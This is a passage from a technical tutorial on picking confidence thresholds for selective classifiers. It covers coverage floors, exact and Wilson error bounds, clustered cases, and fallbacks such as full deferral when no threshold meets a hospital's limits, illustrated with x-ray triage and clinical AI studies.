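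*Audit-First VAPO* gives an example in which a minimum coverage requirement rules out the setting with the lowest risk. The paper describes training a language model on mathematics problems, where an imperfect program decides which proposed updates to the model look correct. The targets were for harmful updates to make up at most 5% of all proposals and for the system to accept at least 25% of proposals. The researchers measured the results of each threshold in three training runs with different random seeds.

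| Threshold percentile | Harmful updates, share of all proposals | Coverage | Harmful share of accepted updates | Runs within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 4.9% | 50.2% | 9.7% | 2 of 3 |
| 60th | 3.7% | 41.3% | 8.9% | 3 of 3 |
| 75th | 2.3% | 28.7% | 8.2% | 3 of 3 |
| 90th | 1.1% | 12.9% | 8.3% | 0 of 3 |
| None (accept all) | 9.1% | 100% | 9.1% | 0 of 3 |

The 90th percentile had the lowest risk by the paper's measure, but its coverage was below the minimum in every run. The minimum seems to have excluded little of value. The fourth column, which is the second divided by the third, shows that accepted updates were almost as likely to be harmful at the 90th percentile as when the system accepted everything. Nearly all of the fall in risk from 9.1% to 1.1% came from accepting fewer updates.

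This is a drawback of counting errors as a share of all cases, because that share equals coverage times selective error and falls whenever coverage does. A floor reduces the problem but does not remove it. In another comparison in the same paper, a system that accepted a random 41% of updates reduced the harmful share of all proposals from 9.1% to 4.0%. It would have met both limits even though 9.6% of the updates it accepted were harmful. A site that wants its accepted cases to be reliable should limit selective error, as the hospital does. *Audit-First VAPO* also uses selective error for its newer method.

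A minimum can also be so high that no confidence score can meet both it and the error limit. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare-disease diagnosis, checks for this before comparing scores.

### Coverage is an estimate too

The classifier accepted 35% of the hospital's 400 validation x-rays at a threshold of 0.90, but its coverage on future x-rays may differ. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{400}}\approx 0.024,$$

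or 2.4 percentage points. For a threshold fixed in advance, the hospital could be 95% confident that true coverage is above about 31%, so 0.90 clears the 30% floor, though not by much. A measured coverage of 31% would also pass the floor, but true coverage could then easily be below 30%.

Estimating coverage requires no labels, so the hospital can run the classifier on 10,000 old x-rays and count how many score at least 0.90. This would cut the standard error to about half a percentage point. The old x-rays have to resemble those the hospital will receive later.

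A network trained for a given coverage still needs this check, because its coverage on new data can fall below the target. *SelectiveNet* trains its network with a penalty that applies only when coverage is below the target and grows with the square of the shortfall. The network trained for 70% coverage accepted 77.3% of new photographs, but the one trained for 95% accepted only 91.0%.

The paper's remedy is to reset the threshold on unlabelled cases, which had little effect on accuracy when the new coverage was close to the one used in training. A network trained for 80% coverage and reset to 90% had a selective error of 2.40%, compared with 2.43% for a network trained for 90%. This worked less well when the change was larger. The network trained for 90% had an error of 0.51% when reset to 70%, compared with 0.32% for the one trained for 70%.

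The margin of 6.8 points given earlier for 400 cases allows for coverage that is too high as well as too low. A site with a minimum coverage only needs to guard against coverage that is too low, so it can use the slightly smaller margin $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. At 95% confidence, this is 6.1 points with 400 cases and 1.2 points with 10,000. A site that wants at least 30% coverage would set its threshold to accept 36.1% of 400 cases, or 31.2% of 10,000.

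These margins are wider than those from the binomial calculation above because they hold for any level of coverage. They also hold for every threshold at once, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. A site can therefore set its threshold using the same unlabelled cases that it uses to estimate coverage, and the margins will still hold.

### How large could the true error be?

Selective error is harder to estimate. The hospital needs to know how high the true selective error could be, given the errors it counted. It can calculate this exactly if the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the validation data.

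Suppose the classifier accepts $m$ validation x-rays at that threshold, and each is an independent draw from the x-rays it would accept in future. Each is then wrong with probability $R$. As *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the written reasoning of language models, notes in a proof, the number of errors $K$ among a given number of accepted cases follows a binomial distribution. The probability of counting $k$ errors or fewer is

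$$\Pr[K\le k]=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}R^{j}(1-R)^{m-j}.$$

This probability falls as $R$ rises, because a worse classifier is less likely to make so few errors. The upper bound $U$, called the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of $R$ at which the probability equals 5%. If the true error were above $U$, a count as low as the one observed would have a probability below 5%. The bound is too low only when such a count occurs, so it is at least as high as the true error in at least 95% of samples.

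With no errors, the sum has a single term and the equation is easy to solve:

$$(1-U)^m=0.05,\qquad U=1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}.$$

For 12 error-free x-rays, $U=1-0.05^{1/12}$, which is 22%. The approximation $3/m$ gives 25% and becomes more accurate as $m$ grows. Calculating the other bounds requires software, such as a spreadsheet with a beta distribution function.

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Measured error | Upper bound (95%) |
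|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 220 | 13 | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.90 | 140 | 6 | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 12 | 0 | 0.0% | 22.1% |

Measured error falls steadily down the table, but the upper bound falls only slightly and then jumps. The hospital's error estimate is least certain at the threshold with the lowest measured error. Between 0.90 and 0.95, measured error drops by more than half, but the bound drops by only 0.6 points because the added uncertainty from the smaller sample offsets most of the improvement.

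All four bounds are above 5%. The hospital's choice of 0.90 is feasible because its measured error rate, 6 in 140, meets the limit, but that count would not be surprising if the true error rate were 8%.

The same calculation shows how many accepted cases the hospital would need for the bound to be at most 5%. There must be enough that a classifier with a true error of 5% would have at most a 5% chance of making as few errors as were observed. If no errors were observed in $m$ accepted cases, that chance is $0.95^m$. We need $0.95^m\le 0.05$, so $m$ must be at least 59.

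| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed to show an error of at most 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 6 | 234 |

With 140 accepted x-rays, the hospital could therefore allow only 2 errors, a measured rate of 1.4%. If the measured rate stayed at 4.3%, the hospital would need more than 2,500 accepted x-rays, which at 35% coverage means labelling more than 7,000. The closer the true error rate is to the limit, the more cases the hospital needs to show that the rate is below it. These figures apply to a single operating point fixed in advance. The hospital would need more cases if it used the same data to pick the best of several.

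### The Wilson bound

Many programs use an approximation instead of the exact bound. The crudest one adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured error, and calculates the standard error from that same measured error. When there are no errors, the standard error is zero, so 12 error-free cases would give an absurd upper bound of 0%.

The Wilson bound avoids this by calculating the standard error from the true error that it is trying to find. It takes the largest $R$ for which the measured error $\hat R$ is no more than $z=1.645$ standard errors too low:

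$$R-\hat R\le z\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{m}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its larger solution is

$$U_W=\frac{\hat R+\dfrac{z^2}{2m}+z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{m}+\dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{m}}.$$

For 6 errors in 140 cases, the Wilson bound is 8.1%, close to the exact bound of 8.3%. The gap is wider with less data. For 1 error in 60 cases, the Wilson bound is 7.1% and the exact bound is 7.7%. For 12 error-free cases, they are 18% and 22%.

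With no errors, the formula reduces to $z^2/(m+z^2)$, which is at most 5% when $m$ is at least $19z^2=51.4$. The Wilson bound therefore requires only 52 error-free cases, seven fewer than the exact bound. But a classifier with a true error of 5% gets 52 cases in a row right with probability $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%, so a site that used the Wilson bound would accept a higher risk of being misled than the 5% it intended. The difference is small, but it arises with few errors and few cases, which is when a minimum-sample rule is supposed to help.

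Software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which uses 1.96 instead of 1.645. The upper end of that interval is intended as a 97.5% bound and requires 73 error-free cases. A site should therefore record the method, the confidence level and whether the bound is one-sided.

### Only accepted cases count

Selective error is measured only on the cases the classifier accepts, so deferred cases provide no information about it. The hospital labelled 400 x-rays, but at a threshold of 0.99 the classifier accepts only 12 of them, and its selective error is estimated from those 12. Readers can't tell this from a report that gives only the size of the validation split.

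To get 59 accepted cases on average, a site needs about 169 labelled cases at 35% coverage, 394 at 15% and nearly 2,000 at 3%. It should plan for somewhat more, because the number accepted varies from sample to sample. If the site has already fixed its threshold, it can score unlabelled cases and ask radiologists to label only a random sample of the accepted ones, which gives the same evidence about selective error with far fewer labels. This method doesn't work as well for choosing among thresholds, because a lower threshold would also accept cases that nobody has labelled.

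### Classes and subgroups

Selective error can look acceptable even when the classifier does badly on one class. Suppose 10 of the 140 x-rays accepted at 0.90 show a fracture, and the six errors are four missed fractures and two false alarms. Selective error is still 4.3%, but the classifier missed 40% of the fractures it accepted, and the upper bound on that miss rate is 70%. Even if it had missed none, the bound would be 26%, so 10 fractures are far too few to show that the classifier finds them reliably.

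Each group of patients also needs enough accepted cases. To show an error of at most 5% in each of five age groups, the hospital would need 59 accepted cases per group, or 295 altogether, even if the classifier made no errors on them. It would have to collect data until the rarest group reached 59. Coverage also has to be measured separately for each group, because an overall coverage of 35% could mean that the classifier accepts half of the adults' x-rays and almost none of the children's.

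*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks what an AI agent proposes to do when it coordinates patient care, such as arranging a transfer to a nursing facility. The researchers took 200 proposals based on synthetic patient records and made five altered versions of each, one for each class of fault, such as citing a policy that does not exist. The system caught 91.1% of the 1,000 altered proposals, a total that does not show how much the rate varied by class. It caught 99–100% in each of four classes, but only 56.5% of the proposals from which the researchers had removed a required item. They attribute the low figure to their test data, since every unaltered proposal already lacked the document in question.

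A sample can even leave out a class entirely. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested their system without the step that checks claims against evidence. It scored 100% accuracy and zero selective error on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims. They warn that this does not show good reasoning, because the system had collapsed to a default answer.

The macro-F1 score in their results shows how a default answer could be right every time. This score averages a measure of success over the three possible labels, and it was only 0.333. If every prediction is correct, each label that occurs in the data scores 1, so an average of one third means that only one of the three labels occurred. Testing more cases with that label would not have measured how well the classifier handles the other two.

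### Repeated cases

The binomial calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the classifier's errors tend to occur together, the number of cases overstates the evidence. For example, the classifier tends to get several x-rays from the same patient all right or all wrong, and an old implant may cause the same error in each one. Errors can also occur together in several cases of one rare disease if the classifier consistently mistakes that disease for another.

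The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which repetition increases the variance of an estimate. Suppose every patient contributes $b$ accepted x-rays, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between errors on two x-rays of the same patient. If one x-ray's error has variance $v$, the number of errors for one patient has variance $bv+b(b-1)\rho v$, since there are $b$ x-rays and $b(b-1)$ ordered pairs of them. Without correlation it would be $bv$. The ratio is

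$$D=1+(b-1)\rho,$$

and $m$ accepted cases are worth about $m/D$ independent ones.

If each patient has five accepted x-rays and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.25, the design effect is 2. The hospital's 140 x-rays then count as 70, and its 6 errors as 3. The measured error is still 4.3%, but the upper bound rises from 8.3% to 10.7%. The number of error-free cases needed to show an error of at most 5% doubles from 59 to 118. Applying the binomial bound to the reduced counts is only approximate, and $\rho$ is hard to estimate from a few dozen patients. A site can avoid both problems by picking one x-ray per patient at random, but this makes the sample smaller.

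Large datasets can also contain many related cases. In their radiotherapy study, Moon and colleagues chose the threshold on 2,407 outlines from just 40 patients, about 60 each. If outlines from the same patient had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 6.9, and the full set would provide about as much information as 350 independent outlines. The 1,000 altered proposals in *ClinGuard* were not independent either, because they came from 200 originals.

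The coverage estimate is less precise too, because the scores of one patient's x-rays are also likely to be similar. If the design effect for acceptance is 2, the standard error of the hospital's 35% coverage rises from 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

### What a fixed minimum can do

Many sites simply require a round number of accepted cases, such as 30 or 50. This does remove the worst estimates. Consider a threshold with a true selective error of 10%, twice the hospital's limit. It can still pass if few errors happen to turn up in the validation split:

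| Accepted cases | Most errors allowed by a 5% limit | Chance that the threshold passes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 28% |
| 30 | 1 | 18% |
| 50 | 2 | 11% |
| 140 | 7 | 3% |

With a minimum of 50 accepted cases, the chance of this mistake is at most about 14%, compared with 28% at 12 cases. It is highest at 60 cases, where the limit allows 3 errors. The reduction is worthwhile because the rule is so easy to apply, but the rule does not bound the true error. A threshold with 2 errors in 50 cases meets both the minimum and the 5% limit, yet its 95% upper confidence bound is 12%. Even with no errors, the bound is 5.8% for 50 cases and 9.5% for 30. So no result from exactly 30 or 50 accepted cases could show, with 95% confidence, that selective error is at most 5%.

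The minimum number of cases should also depend on the error limit. The zero-error calculation requires 59 cases for a 5% limit but 299 for a 1% limit, so a site that tightens its limit should raise its minimum. Dividing 3 by the limit gives roughly the number of cases needed if there are no errors, and even one error would raise that number.

Before the system in *ClinGuard* may influence real decisions, it runs in the background without acting, and clinicians judge a sample of its decisions. Wu and colleagues ask for "a few hundred per pathway and unit", where a pathway is one kind of task and a unit is one part of the hospital. They call this a working minimum and say it is not a validated sample size. Counting each pathway and unit separately is sensible for the reasons given above.

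How much a site can learn from a few hundred cases depends on how many of them the system accepts. If it accepted all 300 cases in a sample, it could make up to 8 errors and still have an upper bound on selective error of no more than 5%. If it accepted only 100 of the 300, it could make at most 1. *ClinGuard* recommends including extra cases near the threshold in the clinicians' sample. These help a site decide where to put the threshold, but they are probably harder than the average accepted case. The site would have to give these cases less weight when estimating selective error, and the simple binomial bound would no longer apply.

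## What should a site do when no operating point is feasible?

Suppose the hospital tightens its limit on selective error from 5% to 3%. It still requires a coverage of at least 30% and at least 50 accepted cases. Every threshold on its menu now breaks a limit:

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Coverage | Selective error | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 400 | 48 | 100% | 12.0% | error |
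| 0.70 | 300 | 24 | 75% | 8.0% | error |
| 0.80 | 220 | 13 | 55% | 5.9% | error |
| 0.90 | 140 | 6 | 35% | 4.3% | error |
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 15% | 1.7% | coverage |
| 0.99 | 12 | 0 | 3% | 0.0% | coverage, number of cases |

When no threshold meets the limits, the selection program has none to return. The hospital has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. X-rays will still arrive in the meantime, so it also needs an interim rule for handling them. That rule belongs in step 1 of the procedure, along with the limits.

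### Finding the cause

Four things can leave a site with no feasible point. The classifier may give too few correct answers for any score to produce one. It may give enough correct answers, but its score may rank them badly. The site may be able to meet each limit separately but not all of them at once. Or the validation split may be too small for the site to tell a good threshold from a bad one.

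A site can look for the limits that conflict by dropping one at a time. Without the coverage floor, the hospital could use a threshold of 0.95. Without the error limit, it could use any threshold from 0.50 to 0.90. Dropping the minimum-sample rule still leaves no feasible threshold. The conflict is therefore between the error limit and the coverage floor.

The menu may also skip over a feasible threshold. Between 0.95 and 0.90, the number of accepted x-rays jumps from 60 to 140. A threshold that accepted exactly 120 would meet the coverage floor, and it would meet the error limit with 3 errors or fewer. The top 60 x-rays already include one error, so the limit would be met only if the next 60 included at most two of the five errors between the two thresholds. If those five errors are scattered at random among the 80 x-rays between the thresholds, the chance of this is about 10%.

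### Too few correct answers

Some combinations of limits are out of reach for any score. Let $A$ be the share of all $N$ cases that the classifier gets right, and let $c$ be its coverage. It accepts $cN$ cases. The number of correct answers among them cannot exceed $cN$, and it cannot exceed $AN$, the number of correct answers in the whole set. Dividing both by $cN$ gives

$$\text{selective accuracy}\le\min\left(1,\frac{A}{c}\right).$$

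The perfect ranking from the first section gives a simple test. A site with an error limit $\lambda$ and a coverage floor $\omega$ needs a classifier whose accuracy $A$ is at least $(1-\lambda)\,\omega$. The hospital needs $0.97\times 0.30=29.1\%$, and its classifier is right on 88% of x-rays, so it passes this test easily. It would fail only if the hospital wanted coverage above $0.88/0.97=90.7\%$.

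*One Score, Two Decisions* describes a case where the ceiling does bind. The programs it studies rank the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature. A clinic would endorse the top-ranked disease for the patients with the highest confidence scores and leave the rest for review. The working target was at least 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, which requires a program to be right on at least 5% of all patients.

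In the study, eight small language models that a hospital could run on its own computers ranked the right disease first for only 0.7% to 4.6% of patients with diseases that affect fewer than ten people in a million. At 10% coverage, the highest accuracy each model could reach on the cases it answered was therefore between 7% and 46%, below the target for all eight. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one about 90% of the time, but it was right on only 4.3% of patients, so even a perfect ranking of its answers could not have raised its accuracy at that coverage above 43%.

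When a classifier fails this test, recalibrating it or inventing a new confidence score won't help it pass, because neither produces any new correct answers. The site can use a more accurate model instead. Three configurations of large DeepSeek models were right on 15.8% to 22.4% of the same patients, so the ceiling ruled out none of them. The site can also lower its requirements, for example by counting a list of five diseases as correct whenever it contains the right one. The test then rules out only four of the eight small models, but the clinician has to work through a list instead of receiving one diagnosis.

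Passing the test proves little, because a model's actual accuracy can be far below its ceiling. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 4.6% of patients, so its accuracy ceiling at 2–3% coverage is 100%, but its most confident answers at that coverage were right only about 11% of the time.

### Scores that rank badly

If the ceiling leaves room, the site can compare its score with a perfect ranking and a random one. Among the hospital's 140 highest-scoring x-rays, a perfect ranking would leave no errors and a random one about 17. The actual score leaves 6, so it is useful but not good enough to meet a 3% limit.

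A different score can sometimes help without any change to the predictions. *One Score, Two Decisions* also tested Exomiser, a program that clinicians use to rank genes that might cause a patient's disease. It ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of patients with the rarest diseases. Its highest score did not help identify those patients, because the top tenth fell inside one block of 228 tied cases. Accuracy in that tenth was between 0% and 4.3%, depending on how the researchers broke the ties. When they ranked the same results by the gap between the first and second scores, accuracy in the top tenth was 29.0%, which is still below 50% but more than double the program's overall accuracy.

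### Too few cases to tell

A threshold can also fail by chance. If the hospital's true selective error at 0.90 were exactly 3%, the hospital would still see 6 or more errors in 140 accepted x-rays about 24% of the time, so the table does not prove that 0.90 breaks the limit.

The problem is worse if a site requires a confidence bound, rather than the measured error, to meet the limit. Showing an error of at most 3% with 95% confidence takes at least 99 accepted cases with no errors. At a threshold of 0.95, the hospital accepts only 60 cases, so that threshold would fail even if all 60 were correct. A site should check for this before paying for labels.

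The best system in the rare-disease study compares a patient's findings with stored disease profiles. It was right on about 81% of the patients in its most confident tenth. Because 81% is barely above 80%, certifying 80% accuracy with 90% confidence would take about 2,660 accepted cases by the study's calculation. At 10% coverage, that means about 26,600 patients with rare diseases. Certifying 70% would take only about 50 accepted cases, and 60% about 20.

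Those figures also assume independent cases, but the system's errors clustered by disease. The researchers estimate a design effect of 2.91, which means their sample gave only as much information as 268 to 322 independent patients would. They also tested a certification procedure that allows for this clustering, and it exceeded its error limit on 11–44% of random splits when applied to diseases that were not in the calibration data.

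### Full deferral

The most cautious fallback is to switch the classifier off and defer every case. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), describe learning algorithms with a similar fallback. The algorithms use one part of the data to pick a single candidate solution and the other part to test whether it meets the user's limits with the required confidence. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

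The UMass web page about this work, *AI Safety*, gives two reasons for such a result. The user may have set limits that cannot all be met at once, as happens with several common definitions of fairness, or may have asked for very high confidence from very little data. Both reasons apply equally to thresholds.

Thomas and colleagues tested one of their algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. It searched for a better insulin dosing rule but kept the existing one until there was enough data to conclude with confidence that a new rule would not increase low blood sugar, which took one to five months of data. The method works because the patient already has a treatment to stay on. A hospital has a similar fallback if its radiologists still read every x-ray, but not if it has already cut their hours because of the classifier.

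Full deferral also has drawbacks. The table compares it with three thresholds from the menu, again assuming that radiologists are wrong on 10% of the x-rays they read, that 100 x-rays arrive each day, and that the radiologists can read 70 of them.

| Setting | X-rays for radiologists (of 400) | Classifier's errors | Errors of classifier and radiologists | Unread x-rays added per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
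| Full deferral | 400 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 340 | 1 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 260 | 6 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

Under full deferral, 300 x-rays would be waiting after ten days, and a late reading can harm a patient as much as a wrong one. Full deferral has zero coverage, so it misses the coverage floor by more than any candidate threshold does. If the floor reflects the workload the radiologists can manage, the hospital can't use full deferral for long without more staff.

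Full deferral causes more errors than any option except accepting everything, but this assumes that radiologists misread 10% of the x-rays. They probably misread a smaller share of the clear-cut x-rays that the classifier would have accepted. If they would misread fewer than 6 of the 140 accepted at the 0.90 threshold, full deferral would cause fewer errors than that threshold. The hospital can check this by having radiologists read those 140 x-rays without seeing the classifier's answers.

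Staff also need to know that the classifier is off. *One Score, Two Decisions* cites earlier research in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its output than when they had no model, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Staff could misread a blank field in the same way.

### Breaking a limit or changing it

The hospital could instead use the threshold that misses its limits by the least, but there is no neutral way to decide which one that is. At 0.90, selective error is 1.3 percentage points too high, and at 0.95, coverage is 15 points too low, so 0.90 looks much closer. As a share of each limit, the error is 43% too high and the coverage 50% too low, so the two thresholds are nearly equal. If the error limit were 2.5% instead of 3%, the figures would be 71% and 50%, and 0.95 would be closer.

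It is better to rank the limits in advance. If the hospital decides that it must never exceed its error limit but can accept less coverage, it drops the coverage floor and takes the threshold with the most coverage that meets the error limit, which is 0.95. The radiologists would then need to read 85 x-rays a day, which adds half as much work as full deferral would. The evidence for this threshold is weak, though, because one error in 60 cases is compatible with a true error rate of over 7%.

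Relaxing the error limit after seeing the results is more tempting and more dangerous. Suppose the true selective error at 0.90 is 6%. A 3% limit allows up to 4 errors in 140, and the chance of meeting it is 7%. A 5% limit allows up to 7 errors, and the chance of meeting it is 39%. A hospital that starts at 3% and moves to 5% whenever nothing passes has only the protection of the 5% limit, even if its written policy sets the limit at 3%.

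If the hospital chooses the new limit by looking at the table of results, the limit gives no protection, because the hospital could find a limit to fit any table. For example, it could set the limit at 4.5% because the 0.90 threshold has an error of 4.3%. It would then be choosing a threshold based on its results and writing a limit to match, which is another round of selection on the same data. Adding candidate thresholds until one passes has the same effect.

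Sometimes the original limit was too strict. The hospital might learn that its own radiologists are wrong on 4% of such x-rays, which would be a reason to reconsider a 3% limit for the classifier. The people who set the original limit should approve any new limit on that basis, record both limits, and test the threshold on fresh cases.

### Preset endpoints and silent defaults

A search program can return a fallback setting when no candidate passes. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one in a study of surgical videos, *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets*. Their system outlines each instrument in a video frame and labels the instrument, its action and the tissue it acts on. One of their reporting rules gives all three labels or none. They searched 202 thresholds for this rule on calibration videos, with an error target of 5%, and found none that met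 the target and allowed any reports.

The search therefore returned its preset endpoint, rejecting everything, and recorded that it had found no feasible point. Xue and colleagues list the rule's error rate at this setting as undefined, so the failed search does not look like a perfect result.

Without such a record, nobody may notice that the search failed. A program might store the best threshold found so far in a variable that starts at 0, and return it unchanged if nothing passes. The classifier then accepts every case. The scikit-fallback tuner that keeps the first of several tied thresholds can produce the same outcome. If every threshold breaks a limit and a user's custom score gives each the same large penalty, they all tie. With two classes and the default settings, the tuner then returns 0.50 and the classifier accepts every case. At the hospital, a search for a threshold with at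 most 3% error would then have put one with 12% error into use.

The program should return a status as well as a threshold, and the software that runs the classifier should start only if the status is "feasible" or names a fallback the site has approved. Thomas and colleagues compared their algorithms with others that always return a solution. Of those others, each of the two designed to be fair broke at least one of the five fairness limits tested.

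### Answering less specifically

Xue and colleagues also studied partial answers. Their system could report only the instrument, or the instrument and its action, when it was unsure of the rest. At an error target of 10%, the all-or-nothing rule kept 1,348 of 8,010 candidate reports on the test videos and rejected the other 6,662. One of the rules that allowed partial reports gave a correct partial report for 5,329 (80%) of those rejected and a wrong report for 928.

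Partial reports are easier to get right, so a site should give them less credit than full ones. In the study, a report that names only the instrument gets a third of the credit of a complete report, and one that names the instrument and its action gets two thirds. A hospital could similarly let its classifier report that an x-ray is abnormal without naming the finding. Whether that saves any work depends on what the radiologist has to do next.

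### More data or a better classifier

More labelled cases help only if the lack of cases caused the problem. At a threshold of 0.95, coverage is 15%, and more data would mostly confirm that this is too low. More data might show that 0.90 is feasible, but only if the true error there is at most 3%, and the measured 4.3% suggests it is higher. The hospital should decide in advance how many cases to add. If it checks after every batch and stops the first time a threshold passes, that threshold is more likely to have passed by chance.

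Switching to a better classifier can remove the first two causes, since it can give more correct answers or rank its answers better. But this option takes the longest, and the hospital has to repeat the whole procedure with validation cases that did not influence the choice of classifier.

### Three tiers at West China Hospital

Sites can arrange several fallbacks in order of cost and decide in advance when to move from one to the next. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such a sequence in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. Their agent, the small language model Qwen3.5-4B, runs on a hospital's own computers. In three of the four groups of cases, it questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis.

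To produce the confidence score, the same model then reread the collected evidence, without the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it, and rated on a five-level scale whether the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. The score is a weighted average of the probabilities it gave to the five levels. This avoided the ties that appeared when the model stated a probability directly, since more than 60% of its stated probabilities were 1.0 or 0.95.

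The researchers fixed the coverage at 50%, the required accuracy among accepted cases at 95%, and the confidence level at 95%. The protocol then works through three tiers on a set of calibration cases:

1. The agent handles each case once. The threshold is the score that accepts the top half of the calibration cases. The tier passes if the Wilson bound, explained in the previous section, puts accuracy among the accepted cases at 95% or more.
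2. If the single run fails, the agent handles each case five times. The score is now the agreement among the five diagnoses, and the answer is their consensus. Cases without a consensus go to a clinician, and the tier has to pass the same test.
3. If both fail, clinicians review every case while the hospital looks for the cause.

With 150 accepted calibration cases, the Wilson test allows at most 3 errors. A measured accuracy of 97% is therefore not enough to pass.

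To test the protocol, the researchers randomly split each group of cases into a calibration part and a test part 200 times. They counted a split as attained if the protocol certified a tier and the tier's accuracy on the test part met the target. A false certification is a split where the tier passed on the calibration part but missed the target on the test part.

| Cases | Calibration cases | Single run passed | Target attained | False certification | Full deferral |
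|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2: 551 patients with one of seven acute conditions | 300 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| CDM: 599 patients with acute abdominal pain | 300 | 17.5% | 96.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| VivaBench: 274 cases from many specialties (target lowered to 90%) | 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 181 patients with liver cancer | 120 | 28.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% |

On MIRA-v2, the single run was nearly always enough. Over the whole group, the accepted half had an accuracy of 98.9%, the same as with five runs, using about a fifth of the computation.

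Abdominal pain usually needed the second tier. A single run was right on 96.7% of the accepted half, which is above the target but too close to it to confirm with 150 cases. On 165 of the 200 splits the protocol moved on to five runs, where accuracy was 99.0%, and that tier passed on all but one of them. In one case of acute gallbladder inflammation, the agent gave the wrong diagnosis in the first run and the right one in the other four. Repetition corrects this kind of random error. The average rose to the equivalent of 4.5 consultations per case, which may be acceptable for an overnight review but not for a patient waiting in a clinic.

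A second tier also gives the system another chance to pass by luck. If two tests on the same data each have a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 10%. Qiu and colleagues describe a stricter version that requires at least 73 error-free accepted cases instead of 52.

### When the second tier fails too

VivaBench shows that a target below the accuracy ceiling can still be far above the accuracy a real score achieves. The agent diagnosed 132 of the 274 cases correctly, or 48.2%. At half coverage it accepts 137 cases, so a perfect ranking would reach 132/137, or 96.4%, just enough for the original 95% target. Ranking by the actual score put 76 correct diagnoses in the accepted half, an accuracy of 55.5%, compared with 66 on average for a random half.

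Repeating the runs did not help much. On the 225 cases with five complete runs, accuracy in the top half was 63.1%. The agent misdiagnosed 31 of them in every run, and for 23 of those it gave five different wrong answers. In one case of tuberculosis of the nervous system, the agent obtained a positive tuberculosis test in three runs and still diagnosed another disease.

A better model helped more. A larger model with 27 billion parameters reached 81.0% in the accepted half, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which runs in the cloud, reached 86.1%. Both fell short of 90%, the target the researchers tried after nothing passed at 95%. They present the lower target as a sensitivity analysis, so readers can see that the original one failed. The 0% false-certification rate on VivaBench is not evidence that the test works, because the protocol never certified anything there.

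For liver cancer, the main problem was the small number of cases. With 60 accepted calibration cases, the Wilson test allows no errors, and the accepted half of the whole group (91 patients) contained one. Each calibration part held about two thirds of the patients, so it included the misclassified patient about two times in three, which is close to the 72% of splits that ended in full deferral. Whether the hospital would have used the system therefore depended largely on whether that patient was in the calibration part.

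The result also depended on which patients and records the hospital had. Of the 181 patients, 156 had the most common type of liver cancer and 25 had a rarer type that starts in the bile ducts. Every patient in the accepted half had the common type. Removing the radiologists' written conclusions from the records lowered accuracy in the accepted half from 98.9% to 94.5%, and removing all imaging reports lowered it to 84.6%. Adding 333 patients, nearly half of whom had the rarer type, raised that type's share from 14% to 37% and lowered accuracy to 88.3%. The larger model did not reach 95% on this group either. The protocol certified the system less often as the rarer type became more common.

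### Stricter targets and looser tests

Raising the accuracy target from 95% to 98% made the protocol almost unusable. It ended in full deferral on 85.5% of splits for MIRA-v2 and 88.5% for abdominal pain. At 98%, passing the Wilson test requires at least 133 accepted cases with no errors, and one error among 150 is enough to fail. The system was as accurate as before, but 300 calibration cases were usually too few to show that it met the higher target.

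The researchers also tried choosing the threshold that gave the most coverage while still meeting the target on the calibration cases, instead of fixing coverage at 50%. The share of splits that met the target on the test part then dropped substantially, which they attribute to overfitting. A site that finds nothing feasible at its chosen coverage may be tempted to choose its threshold this way.

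Loosening the test did not help. When the researchers lowered the confidence level from 95% to about 84% for the liver records without written conclusions, the protocol certified the system on 22.5% of splits, and in every one of those the system missed the target on the test part. The method partly explains this. The accepted half contained only five errors, and the looser test allows one among 60 cases, so whenever the calibration part passed, most of the errors had to be in the test part.

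Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the 200 splits reuse one fixed set of past cases for each group, so the splits overlap heavily and provide much less evidence than 200 separate trials would. The first two groups also share 88 hospital stays, although removing these did not change the conclusions. The study did not follow any patients after the system went into use.

It also counts full deferral as costing nothing, because it measures only computing, not clinicians' time. The paper notes that clinicians who must check every case under a heavy workload tend to dismiss alerts by reflex. A hospital comparing the three tiers would have to include the cost of reviewing every case in the third tier's total, and may find that five runs are cheap by comparison.

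## Why does meeting the limits on validation data give no statistical guarantee?

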